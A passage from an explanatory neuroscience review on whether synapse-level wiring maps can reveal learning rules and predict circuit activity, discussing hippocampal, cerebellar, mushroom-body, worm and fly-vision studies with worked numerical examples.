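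On a simple Hebbian account, tagged CA3 neurons should connect preferentially to tagged CA1 neurons, and the synapses between them should be the ones that grew. The team found neither. About 85 percent of the terminals on tagged axons contacted untagged dendrites, and the proportion was similar for untagged axons. The sizes of the synapses followed the sending neuron alone:

| Which neurons carried the tag | Median spine head volume (µm³) | Median axon terminal volume (µm³) |
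|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| Receiving neuron only | 0.024 | 0.13 |
| Sending neuron only | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.031 | 0.21 |

Spine heads were about 30 percent larger when the sending neuron carried the tag, whether or not the receiving neuron did. In mice that visited the same place without shocks, the tagged neurons showed no such growth. A rule that fits these results would need the sending neuron's activity, x, and some signal linked to the shock, like M in a three-factor rule, but not the receiving neuron's activity, y.

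This seems to contradict the rat data from the same part of the hippocampus, where synapses from one axon matched in size only when they shared a dendrite. The two results can both be true because spine heads vary 60-fold in volume, and a 30 percent shift in the median hardly shows against that range. One frightening episode may have changed the synapses slightly, depending on the sending neuron, but their sizes would still mostly reflect a much longer history of both the sending and receiving neurons.

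Two limits of the method also prevent the results from refuting Hebbian rules outright. First, the tag marks neurons whose activity passed a threshold at some time during the experience, whereas a Hebbian rule depends on activity on both sides of one synapse at nearly the same moment. Two tagged neurons may never have fired together, and an untagged neuron may have fired at the right moment but too little to trigger the tag. Second, the connections were examined a week after learning, and Uytiepo and colleagues note that light microscopy at earlier times suggests that CA3 and CA1 neurons active together do connect preferentially. A Hebbian phase might come first, and a different process might then reorganise the connections. Their data count most heavily against the idea that a memory lasts because the neurons active during learning stay strongly connected to one another.

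The team also found that tagged axons had 1.6 times as many terminals that each contacted several spines as untagged axons did. On tagged axons, 26 percent of these terminals contacted more than two spines, compared with 11 percent on untagged axons. This part of the result is less secure, because *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that such complex terminals became less common in the same area after the same type of training.

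### What the distribution of sizes can reveal

A different clue comes from the sizes of many synapses taken together. In most studies these are roughly log-normal, meaning that most synapses are small, a few are very large, and the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, use this to study one part of the learning rule. They separate the signal g that reaches a synapse, which carries the credit or blame, from the way the synapse turns that signal into a change. Two simple possibilities for positive weights are:

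Additive: new w = w + η · g

Multiplicative: new w = w · e^(η · g)

Given the same signal, an additive update changes weak and strong synapses by the same amount, while a multiplicative update changes them by the same percentage. Many small additive changes produce a bell curve in the weights, and many small multiplicative changes produce one in the logarithms of the weights.

A neuron with two weights shows how the choice affects the outcome of learning. Its inputs are 1 and 2, and it has to output 5, so infinitely many pairs of weights work, as long as w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Both weights start at 0.1, which gives an output of 0.3. An error-correcting signal is proportional to the input, so at every step the signal for w₂ is twice that for w₁.

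With additive updates, w₂ gains twice as much as w₁. The output has to rise by 4.7, and if w₁ gains a, the output rises by a + 2 · 2a = 5a. So a is 0.94, and the weights end at (1.04, 1.98). With multiplicative updates, learning multiplies w₁ by some factor k and w₂ by k². The final weights must satisfy:

0.1k + 2 · 0.1k² = 5

The solution is k ≈ 4.76, which puts the weights at about (0.48, 2.26). Both neurons used the same error signal and now give exactly the right output, but anyone who knew the weights started at 0.1 could tell the two updates apart. The end state is more informative here than in the earlier example because this problem has many solutions instead of one.

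This works only if the starting point is known. Additive updates that began at (0.08, 1.46) would also end at (0.48, 2.26), since w₁ would gain 0.4 and w₂ would gain 0.8. Someone who saw only the final weights would have no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

Pogodin and colleagues proved a more general result for large networks. If learning changes the weights only slightly and the inputs aren't strongly correlated, the total weight changes follow a bell curve when measured on the scale that suits the true update. That scale is the weights themselves for additive updates and their logarithms for multiplicative ones. A badly wrong scale distorts the curve. They tested this by retraining image-recognition networks with known updates, and the method distinguished multiplicative from non-multiplicative updates every time.

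They then applied the idea to the spine volumes that Dorkenwald and colleagues had measured in mouse cortex, where nobody knew the starting sizes. Multiplicative updates fitted the data if each synapse had started at one of two sizes. But with a different distribution of starting sizes, the data also fitted an update with the opposite tendency, which changes strong synapses less than weak ones. Pogodin and colleagues still think the data rule out ordinary additive updates. That conclusion also depends on the starting sizes, because small additive changes would have left them nearly log-normal if they were log-normal before learning. Repeated imaging in the auditory cortex of living rodents favours multiplicative changes, though those animals weren't learning a particular task.

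Even a firm answer would leave the teaching signal unknown. The bell-curve result holds for many tasks and error signals, so researchers can study the form of the update without knowing what the animal was trying to learn. For the same reason, they can't use the result to tell whether the signal was a dopamine broadcast or a separate error for each neuron. Paired synapses can't show this either, since both synapses in a pair would receive the same signal in either case. Preserved tissue can exclude some ways a synapse might respond to a teaching signal, but identifying the signal takes evidence about where it came from or when it arrived.

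## Two circuits where wiring pointed to a learning rule

In two circuits, the anatomy suggests where a teaching signal comes from. One is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the vertebrate brain that helps coordinate movement. The other is the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that links smells to reward and punishment. In each, a separate set of fibres delivers a signal to the synapses that learning changes. These two circuits are the best cases for the view that wiring can lead researchers to a learning rule.

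### The cerebellum's two inputs

The outer sheet of the cerebellum has only one kind of output cell, the Purkinje cell, which inhibits the neurons it contacts. Each Purkinje cell receives two kinds of input. The first begins with mossy fibres, which carry information about the senses, the body and planned movements to granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the brain. About 200,000 granule cell axons, called parallel fibres, run through each Purkinje cell's flat, fan-shaped dendrites. The second input is a single climbing fibre from the inferior olive, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem. It winds around the Purkinje cell's dendrites and strongly excites the cell.

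In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, Marr (1969) proposed that a Purkinje cell's 200,000 parallel fibres carry information about the current situation and that its climbing fibre signals what the cell should learn to do. He supposed that each cell in the olive responds to an instruction for one small piece of movement. When someone rehearses an action, the climbing fibre fires when that piece is due, while some of the parallel fibres are active. If the synapses from those active fibres grow stronger, the situation alone will later make the Purkinje cell fire, and the action can run without step-by-step instructions.

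Marr also proposed a function for the granule cells. Each has only four or five inputs, and he supposed that it fires when some number R of them are active together. If two patterns of mossy fibre activity share a fraction s of their active fibres, they share only about s^R of the combinations that can fire a granule cell. When R is 4, two patterns that overlap by half would share only about 6 percent of these combinations (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). This makes it much easier for a Purkinje cell to learn different responses to similar situations.

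### Strengthening or weakening

Albus (1971), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, reached a similar theory independently. He and Marr both drew on a 1967 book by John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai for most of their anatomy. Albus likened the circuit to the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learns to classify patterns by correcting its errors. He agreed with Marr about which synapses change and which fibre instructs them, but he disagreed about the direction. If x is the activity of a parallel fibre and c is the activity of the climbing fibre, the two rules are:

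Marr: Δw = +η · x · c

Albus: Δw = −η · x · c

Albus gave three reasons why learning should weaken synapses rather than strengthen them. First, recordings showed that a Purkinje cell stops firing for 15 to 30 milliseconds after a burst from the climbing fibre. To learn to pause at that moment without the climbing fibre, the cell must receive less excitation. Second, the Perceptron learns by correcting errors, and weakening the synapses that made a cell fire at the wrong time is a simple way to do this. Third, strengthening could run out of control, because a stronger synapse makes the cell fire more, which strengthens the synapse further until it reaches its maximum strength. With enough practice, nearly every synapse would reach that maximum, and the cell could no longer distinguish one situation from another. Weakening slows down by itself because a weaker synapse contributes less to the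 next error.

Anatomy could not settle the disagreement because the same wiring would serve either rule, but physiological experiments did. In 1982 Ito and colleagues showed that the synapses weaken when parallel fibres and the climbing fibre are active together, as Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues recount in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (2020). Experimenters later found that the same synapses strengthen when the parallel fibres are active without the climbing fibre. Marr was therefore wrong that the climbing fibre strengthens these synapses, a claim he had described as essential to his theory, but the results were consistent with his broader idea that climbing fibres guide changes at these synapses.

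Kawato and colleagues show that the two effects together can amount to an error-correcting rule:

Δw = −η · (C − C₀) · x

Here C is the climbing fibre's firing rate and C₀ is its resting rate. Active synapses weaken when C rises above C₀ and strengthen when it falls below. The minus sign is appropriate because the Purkinje cell's output is inhibitory. The rule reduces the error only if C − C₀ represents the error and the circuits beyond the Purkinje cell turn its output into a correction in the right direction. Researchers have confirmed both conditions in detail for several reflexes that stabilise the eyes, but checking them for most other movements is still very difficult. C also has little room to fall below C₀, because the resting rate is only about one spike per second.

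Chemistry inside the synapse determines the timing. Activity in a parallel fibre produces a messenger molecule, IP3, which acts as an eligibility trace and takes roughly 100 milliseconds to peak. The climbing fibre's signal usually arrives about 100 milliseconds after the parallel fibre's and quickly lets in calcium, just as IP3 is peaking. Together, the IP3 and calcium trigger a much larger surge of calcium, which weakens the synapse.

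### Later complications

Marr predicted that no other synapses in the cerebellum would change, although he did not consider this essential. Physiologists have since found plasticity at many of them. Kawato and colleagues still think the early theories emphasised the right synapses, because those between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells outnumber all the other plastic ones by 50 to 1. But some memories seem to move from these synapses to others in the cerebellar nuclei, the clusters of neurons that receive the Purkinje cells' output. Unlike Marr, Albus expected changes at the parallel fibres' synapses on stellate cells, which inhibit Purkinje cells. He predicted that most of these synapses would weaken, but *Gating by Memory* reports that they strengthen when parallel fibre activity is paired with climbing fibre activity. Albus was therefore right about the direction of change at the synapses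 on Purkinje cells and largely wrong about it at those on stellate cells, even though the same climbing fibre guides both changes.

Critics have argued that the climbing fibre's teaching signal carries too little information to teach anything precise, because the fibre seems either to fire or not to fire. Najafi and Medina (2013), in *Beyond "all-or-nothing" climbing fibers*, answer that Purkinje cells can represent the signal in graded form. Other researchers accept that climbing fibres matter but propose different learning algorithms. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time* treats the circuit as learning from reward and punishment instead of from a specified error, and *Cerebellar learning using perturbations* suggests a form of trial and error. Researchers still disagree about the algorithm even though the basic wiring has been clear since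 the 1960s.

Newer wiring studies have mostly corrected the anatomy assumed in the early theories. Marr and Albus assumed that a parallel fibre contacts nearly every Purkinje cell it passes. In 2026, *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells as a substrate for diverse representational* noted that a considerable fraction of these fibres pass within reach of a Purkinje cell without making a synapse. The early theories also treated the mossy fibres' connections to granule cells as random, which Marr suspected was false. Electron microscopy has since shown that granule cells share inputs more often than chance would predict, according to *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*. These findings change estimates of how well the circuit can separate similar situations, but they don't directly show how a synapse changes.

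### An odour's path through the mushroom body

The fly's mushroom body has a similar layout. Odour molecules activate receptor neurons in the antennae and nearby organs. According to *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, most of these neurons have one type of receptor, and neurons with the same type send their signals to the same relay station, one of 51. Projection neurons carry the signals on to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, which play much the same role as granule cells. Each odour activates only a small share of the Kenyon cells.

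The axons of the Kenyon cells run side by side through 15 compartments. In each compartment they contact output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids the odour. Particular types of dopamine neuron also reach each compartment, where their branches overlap precisely with the dendrites of the output neurons. Broadly, the PPL1 cluster of dopamine neurons signals punishment and the PAM cluster signals reward.

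Once experimenters know what the output neurons do, the layout suggests whether dopamine strengthens or weakens synapses. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* found that switching on certain output neurons attracted flies, even though dopamine in the same compartments taught flies to avoid an odour. Other output neurons repelled flies, and dopamine in their compartments taught attraction. Both results make sense if dopamine weakens the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto the output neurons. Punishment would then make the odour less able to drive approach, and reward would make it less able to drive avoidance.

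### The rule and the experiments behind it

Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, confirmed the weakening directly. When they presented an odour while activating specific dopamine neurons, the output neuron's response to that odour fell. The order of the two events mattered, and dopamine acted only within its own compartment. In a Medical Xpress article (2015), team member Turner put the average drop in synaptic strength at around 80 percent.

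A simple calculation shows why such a large change need not spoil the fly's other memories. Suppose each odour activates a random 10 percent of 2,000 Kenyon cells, or 200 cells, and all synapses start at equal strength. If training with one odour weakens its 200 synapses on an output neuron by 80 percent, the neuron's response to that odour also falls by 80 percent. The response to a second odour falls by only about 8 percent, because the two odours share only about 20 cells. Hige and colleagues found that the overlap between the active cells determines how far a memory spreads from one odour to another.

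In *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, Aso and Rubin (2016) used red light to activate one type of dopamine neuron in freely moving flies at different times relative to a 10-second puff of odour. If the activation came within 30 seconds after the odour began, the flies learned to avoid the odour. If the activation came 20 to 60 seconds before the odour, they learned to like it. This makes sense for the animal, because an odour that follows a punishment signals that the danger is over. Activating the same neurons again a few minutes after training, without any odour, almost eliminated the learned avoidance.

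In *Distinct Dopamine Receptor Pathways Underlie the Temporal Sensitivity of Associative Learning* (2019), Handler, Graham and colleagues recorded neurons and behaviour at the same time. They could create and reverse an attraction to an odour from one trial to the next by changing the order of odour and dopamine. Synaptic changes in both directions accompanied these reversals. Two dopamine receptors, DopR1 and DopR2, contribute to this sensitivity to timing.

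Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, write the rule as:

dw/dt = D̄ · K − K̄ · D

K and D are the activities of the Kenyon cell and the dopamine neuron, and K̄ and D̄ are traces of their recent activity that fade with time. If the odour comes first, K̄ is still high when the dopamine neuron fires, so the second term dominates and the synapse weakens. If dopamine comes first, D̄ is high when the Kenyon cell fires, and the synapse strengthens.

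Neuroscientists often group this with three-factor rules, but one factor seems to be missing, because the change doesn't appear to depend on whether the output neuron fires. The Kenyon cell's activity alone leaves the trace, and dopamine determines what happens next. The fear-memory results from the mouse hippocampus fitted a similar rule.

A single set of numbers doesn't describe the whole mushroom body either. Aso and Rubin activated dopamine neurons that together serve 11 of the 15 compartments and found large differences in the memories they produced. One type produced the strongest memory after a single session, but even after ten sessions, the memory was gone four days later. Another produced no detectable memory after one session, but ten sessions produced a memory that lasted at least four days. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity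 across Individual Boutons* reports differences even within single axons. After training, calcium signals grew at some release sites and shrank at others, depending on how strongly each site had responded before. The formula therefore summarizes a compartment's average behavior well, but it may not be the rule that any single synapse follows.

### What the wiring map added

Most of this work on adult flies came before Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020) presented a full synapse-level map of the adult mushroom body in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*. Earlier anatomical studies had shown the compartments, and experiments had revealed the learning rule. The detailed maps helped show what controls the dopamine neurons, which is a different part of the learning algorithm.

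In *Recurrent architecture for adaptive regulation of learning in the insect brain* (2020), Eschbach and colleagues mapped all the circuitry that feeds the dopamine neurons of a fly larva's mushroom body. They found many neurons that carry signals from the output neurons back to the dopamine neurons, including links between the systems for reward and punishment. What a larva has already learned can therefore affect the dopamine signals that guide its later learning. They also recorded from some of these neurons and built models of the circuit. In the models, the feedback made learning more flexible.

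Jiang and Litwin-Kumar tested what such feedback is good for in a simulated circuit with 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons. They first set the connections among the output, dopamine and feedback neurons by gradient descent, the method used to train most artificial networks. This step stood in for evolution and development. Then they fixed those connections and let the network learn new odours using only the dopamine rule.

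Networks without feedback could learn that an odour predicts a reward, but only networks with feedback could also learn to drop the association when the reward stopped coming and to transfer it to a second odour that predicted the first. Real flies can also make this transfer, according to *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila*. The simulated dopamine neurons responded to many things, but the strongest pattern across them resembled reward minus expected reward, although nobody had built that signal into the model.

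This is good evidence that feedback can turn a simple rule into a more capable algorithm, but it isn't evidence that the fly uses the same feedback signals, because Jiang and Litwin-Kumar optimised the connection strengths instead of copying them from a map. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* comes closer to the real circuit. Its model combines the fly's wiring with recordings of dopamine neurons' spikes from a study of more than 500 flies. In its account, early training weakens an inhibitory signal from one output neuron to other dopamine neurons, which lets them start a longer-lasting memory.

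Even with the map, more than one rule remains possible. In the simulations of Jiang and Litwin-Kumar, long training drove most synapses towards zero until they added a term that lets dopamine without odour strengthen synapses. *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body of Drosophila* proposes a different formula for the same connections:

Δw = δ · (k + w − 1)

Here k is the Kenyon cell's activity, δ is the effect of dopamine and 1 is the synapse's resting strength. If δ = −0.5, a synapse at rest with an active Kenyon cell (k = 1) falls from 1 to 0.5. If dopamine then arrives without the odour (k = 0), the synapse recovers to 0.75. So both formulas can explain why dopamine alone erases a memory, and choosing between them requires measuring synapses or behaviour, for example by fitting computer models to flies' choices.

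The dopamine neurons may not carry only a teaching signal either. Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026) report in *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* that single dopamine neurons can also affect memory retrieval and immediate movement. Someone who had only the wiring could easily and wrongly conclude that teaching is such a neuron's only role.

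### Does the cerebral cortex share these features?

Both circuits have few layers, and a single layer of plastic synapses connects the cells that represent the situation to the output cells. This keeps the credit assignment problem small, because the teaching signal can go straight to the synapses that need to change. The same structure repeats many times, so researchers can study one unit and look for its counterpart elsewhere. The teaching signal also has its own pathway, which experimenters can stimulate separately. It also helped that researchers already knew roughly what each circuit was for. *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* cites the cerebellum's three layers, small number of cell types and established role in movement as reasons it suits this kind of study.

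The cerebral cortex may share too few of these features for the approach to carry over. Many of its neurons are several synapses from any output, and it has no obvious counterpart to the climbing fibre. Albus suggested that visual cortex needs criss-crossing connections to detect features such as lines and edges wherever they appear, which would make any learning circuit within it less regular. Kawato and colleagues add that circuits vary much more from region to region in the cortex than in the cerebellum. They also warn that regions with the same wiring wouldn't necessarily use the same algorithm.

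Optimists answer that the cortex shares some of these features in a less tidy form. It has layers and recurring cell types, and dopamine reaches parts of it. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* notes that the layout that spreads signals over a larger population of cells also occurs in the hippocampus, so it isn't unique to the cerebellum and the mushroom body. Some experiments suggest that individual cortical neurons receive their own teaching signals. If the pathways that carry these signals are hard to pick out from the surrounding wiring, a detailed wiring map is more useful in the cortex than it was in the cerebellum, where anatomists could see the climbing fibres without one.

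The first answer has more evidence so far, but the second gives a good reason to map the inputs to cortical neurons. If a map revealed a candidate teaching pathway, experimenters would know which fibres to stimulate. They would still have to measure the effect, because the same signal can have opposite effects in different circuits. For example, a large rise in calcium at a synapse weakens it in the cerebellum but strengthens it in the cerebral cortex.

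## Whether a wiring map determines what a circuit does

Every learning rule described so far uses neural activity as an input. To work out how a Hebbian synapse would change, a researcher needs the activity of both neurons, x and y, which preserved tissue doesn't show. One way around this is to simulate the activity in a computer model built from the mapped connections. This works only if the wiring, perhaps with some extra information, determines the activity.

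### One set of synapses, many rhythms

A few neurons in the lobster produce the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern that drives muscles in the stomach. Neuroscientists know the circuit's connections and can easily measure its output. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a simplified circuit with three cells and seven synapses. They combined five or six strengths for each synapse with five or six versions of each cell that differed in their ion channels. About 2.2 percent of the circuits (452,516) matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures of the rhythm. Two of these circuits produced very similar rhythms even though the properties the team compared differed at least threefold.

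That result is mainly a problem for inferring synapses from activity. Using a wiring map requires the opposite inference, from synapses to activity, and the same simulations show that this can fail too. Prinz and colleagues give five examples of circuits with identical synapses but different cells, so a perfect map of the synapses would be the same for all five. Only one produced the normal sequence. In the others, two cells fell silent, the bursts became irregular, one cell skipped every second cycle, or the cells fired in the wrong order.

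In this circuit, the properties that a wiring map omits may matter more than those it includes. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models that all produced a normal rhythm. They randomly changed either the 27 numbers that describe each model's ion channels or the seven that describe its synapses. In all 100 models, changing the channels disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synapses by the same percentage. Part of the difference may arise because 27 changes do more damage than seven. Cells that generate their own bursts also depend heavily on their channels, so the result may not hold for other kinds of circuits.

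### Signals that bypass the synapses

The worm *C. elegans* has a complete wiring map, so researchers can test in living animals whether the map determines what a circuit does. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms while recording the other neurons by calcium imaging. Their data cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

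The team compared these responses with a simulation based on the map. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and estimated from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The simulation also included indirect routes, in which one neuron affects another through several intermediates. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, the R² between predicted and measured responses was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

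Wrong connection strengths or signs could have caused some of the error, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor. They then tested mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals that spread through the tissue instead of crossing a synapse. The mutants' responses agreed better with the map. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent.

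This is direct evidence that signals outside the wiring affect activity within seconds. However, they explain only part of the mismatch, because the map predicted even the mutants' responses poorly. The simulation's assumptions about timing and how neurons combine their inputs could account for some of the rest. Diffusing chemicals may also be unusually effective in an animal as small as a worm. Randi and colleagues note that larger brains might limit how fast and how far such signals act.

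### What a few recordings can add

Many neuroscientists regard a wiring map as necessary but not sufficient for understanding what a circuit does, according to the review *Connectomes*. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used pairs of simulated networks to study how much other information is needed. One network, the teacher, represents a brain. The other, the student, has exactly the same connections but lacks information about the teacher's individual cells, such as each neuron's gain (how strongly it responds to its input).

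Training the student on the teacher's task often isn't enough to reproduce the teacher's activity, as Beiran, in a talk titled *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, explains. A circuit with two neurons, A and B, shows why. Both receive the same input through a synapse of strength 1, and an output neuron adds their activity together. The task is to produce an output of 2 when the input is 1, so the two gains have to add up to 2:

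| | Gain of A | Gain of B | Activity of A | Activity of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Student | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The student has the right wiring and performs the task perfectly, but the activity of both its neurons is wrong. Recording neuron A in the teacher solves the problem. A's activity is 1.5, so B must supply the remaining 0.5 and doesn't need to be recorded. This inference requires the map, because without it the strengths of the synapses onto the output neuron would also be unknown, and B could have almost any activity.

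Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same pattern in larger networks. They trained students to match a sample of the teacher's neurons, then tested whether the students could predict the rest. Students with the teacher's wiring did so well above chance even when the sample was small, whereas students without it failed. Two of the simulated teachers had real fly wiring, one from a larva's movement circuits and the other from the compass circuit that tracks an adult fly's heading.

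The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to make up the network's activity. If a network has 1,000 neurons but its activity is always a mixture of three patterns, three numbers describe its state at any moment, and recording a few well-chosen neurons can reveal them. A network of 100 neurons that mixes 50 patterns would need more recordings. The theory also identifies which neurons would be most informative to record.

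This is encouraging for large brains, where recording every neuron is infeasible. But the student's equations had the same form as the teacher's, so only the values of some properties were missing. A model of the worm that contained only synapses would omit another way that neurons communicate, and better gains might not make up for it. Dimensionality also depends on what the animal is doing. Recordings made during one simple task could determine the activity for that task but leave it uncertain for others.

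### Predicting activity from wiring and a task

The best evidence that wiring can predict activity comes from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the circuits that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties and that connection strength is proportional to the number of synapses, with a separate scaling factor for each pair of types. These assumptions left 734 unknown parameters, whereas a model without the map would have had well over a million.

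The team assumed that the circuit's task is to estimate how things move across the fly's field of view. They set the unknown numbers by training the model on video clips, using backpropagation to improve its motion estimates. They used no neural recordings for training, but afterwards compared the model's activity with the results of 26 earlier experimental studies.

The team trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values and examined the ten that performed best. For all 32 cell types with a known preference for light or dark, the median response of these versions had the right preference. The model also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion and that the neurons feeding them are not selective for direction. It made some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes in a cell type called Tm4.

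Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they kept the full wiring but gave the unknown numbers random values, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark accurately, but it predicted direction selectivity poorly. The task was therefore needed to predict properties that depend on timing. When they trained the model on the task but gave it only a coarse map of which cell types connect, its predictions were also poor.

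Even together, the wiring and the task did not always determine how a neuron responded. One type of T4 neuron preferred upward motion in some of the 50 trained versions, preferred downward motion in others and had no preference in the rest. The real neuron prefers upward motion, and the versions that matched it had the lowest average error on the task, at 5.297. The versions that preferred downward motion had an error of 5.316, less than half a percent higher. Selecting only the versions that preferred upward motion also gave the right responses in two types of neuron that send input to T4. As in the simulations by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, measuring one part of the circuit removed uncertainty about others.

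Sparse wiring, in which each neuron connects to only a small share of the neurons it could reach, also helped. If a layer of 100 neurons feeds another layer of 100, there are 10,000 possible connections. If a map shows that 10 percent of them exist, only 1,000 connection strengths remain to be estimated, compared with 8,000 if 80 percent exist. With 8,000 unknown strengths, many more combinations can perform the same task.

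Lappalainen and colleagues tested whether a network's connections determine how its neurons respond, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the original, trained it on the same task and compared the neurons' responses. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also gave the second network rough estimates of the original's connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every level of sparsity. Synapse sizes in a real wiring map could therefore be very useful, even if they indicate connection strength only roughly.

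A study of 3,400 trained networks supports the idea that both tasks and sparse wiring narrow the range of solutions a network can learn. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on harder tasks had more similar patterns of activity over time but less similar weights. Penalties that pushed networks towards sparse connections made both activity and weights more similar.

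The fly's motion circuits were a favourable case because decades of research had established roughly what they compute. The fly's visual system also repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, so the team could reuse one set of numbers throughout. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) points out that the unknown numbers might need refitting if researchers assumed a different task. For much of the cerebral cortex, nobody can name the task as confidently, and a wrong guess could produce a model that performs the assumed task well but has the wrong neural activity.

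### Comparing real wiring with rewired copies

If a circuit's exact wiring matters for what it does, scrambling the connections should change how well it works. Researchers tested this repeatedly in 2026 using wiring maps of flies. A common control is degree-preserving rewiring, which replaces the connections A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs, but its partners change.

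Real wiring can lose its advantage when the comparison is fair. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used the same network as Lappalainen and colleagues to identify the direction of moving edges. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with random wiring. But both networks had started from settings that earlier training had adapted to the real wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random settings, the errors differed by only 0.002, in favour of the random network. The real network had also seemed to need less activity, but not when compared with rewired copies that kept each node's number of connections.

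Dhiman's results undermine the original comparison but don't show that wiring is unimportant. The networks trained for at most ten steps, so the test covered only the very start of learning. The degree-preserving copies also kept at least two thirds of the original wiring, because Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each and a swap changes two of the 1.5 million connections. *FlyHack* (2026), a set of tests on the same visual model, raises the broader problem that differences in training and in the timing of neurons' responses can look like effects of wiring when researchers compare the model with other kinds of network.

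The fly's compass circuit gave a mixed result. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Yad, who trained a model with 434 neurons to remember a heading. With the real wiring, the typical error was 1.7 degrees, lower than in 29 of 30 random networks. Yad also tested 30 copies that shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections. Six of these did at least as well as the real wiring, which is too many to establish an advantage. When the model had to update its heading as the fly turned, all 30 copies did better than the real wiring.

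In movement control, the real wiring still had an advantage over a rewired version. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes networks that learned to control a simulated fly's body. During fast turns, the angle error was 8.29 with the real wiring and 13.55 with degree-preserving rewiring, which shuffles the connections but keeps the number each neuron has. The network with the real wiring also learned faster.

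Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, connected a model of the fly's eye to a map of its whole brain. The real wiring was slightly but consistently better at recognising shapes and comparing numbers of dots than rewired copies with connections of similar length. One set of copies kept all the connections and only redistributed the synapses among them, so the number of synapses in each connection seems to matter too.

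Networks rewired with unrestricted long connections distinguished circles from stars with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the fly's real wiring. Long connections still helped when Correig-Fraga and colleagues removed enough of them to match the fly's total wiring length. In their simulation, signals had only three steps to travel from the eye to the Kenyon cells, which favored connections that spread signals quickly. The fly's wiring may therefore be efficient for a brain that has to keep its connections short, but not the best for the task.

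Rewiring can create such shortcuts even when it preserves the number of connections. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated animals that searched for food and evolved over 600 generations. In the real wiring, 0.012 percent of the output from the smell system went straight to the groups of neurons that carry movement commands. Two standard kinds of rewiring raised this to more than 10 percent. Park found no difference in average success over the whole run, and in the last test the real wiring did worse than both rewired versions. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that degree-preserving rewiring also shortened the routes from sensory neurons to outputs and removed many two-way connections.

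Exact wiring may affect some aspects of activity more than others, which would help explain these conflicting results. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compared a fly larva's brain with 1,000 rewired copies. The overall response depended mainly on the number and strength of each neuron's connections, while exact wiring determined where inputs went and which patterns of activity the mushroom body could produce. Task scores could easily fail to show such differences, since two networks can give the same answers with different activity, as the student and teacher did.

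### A chip with known wiring and activity

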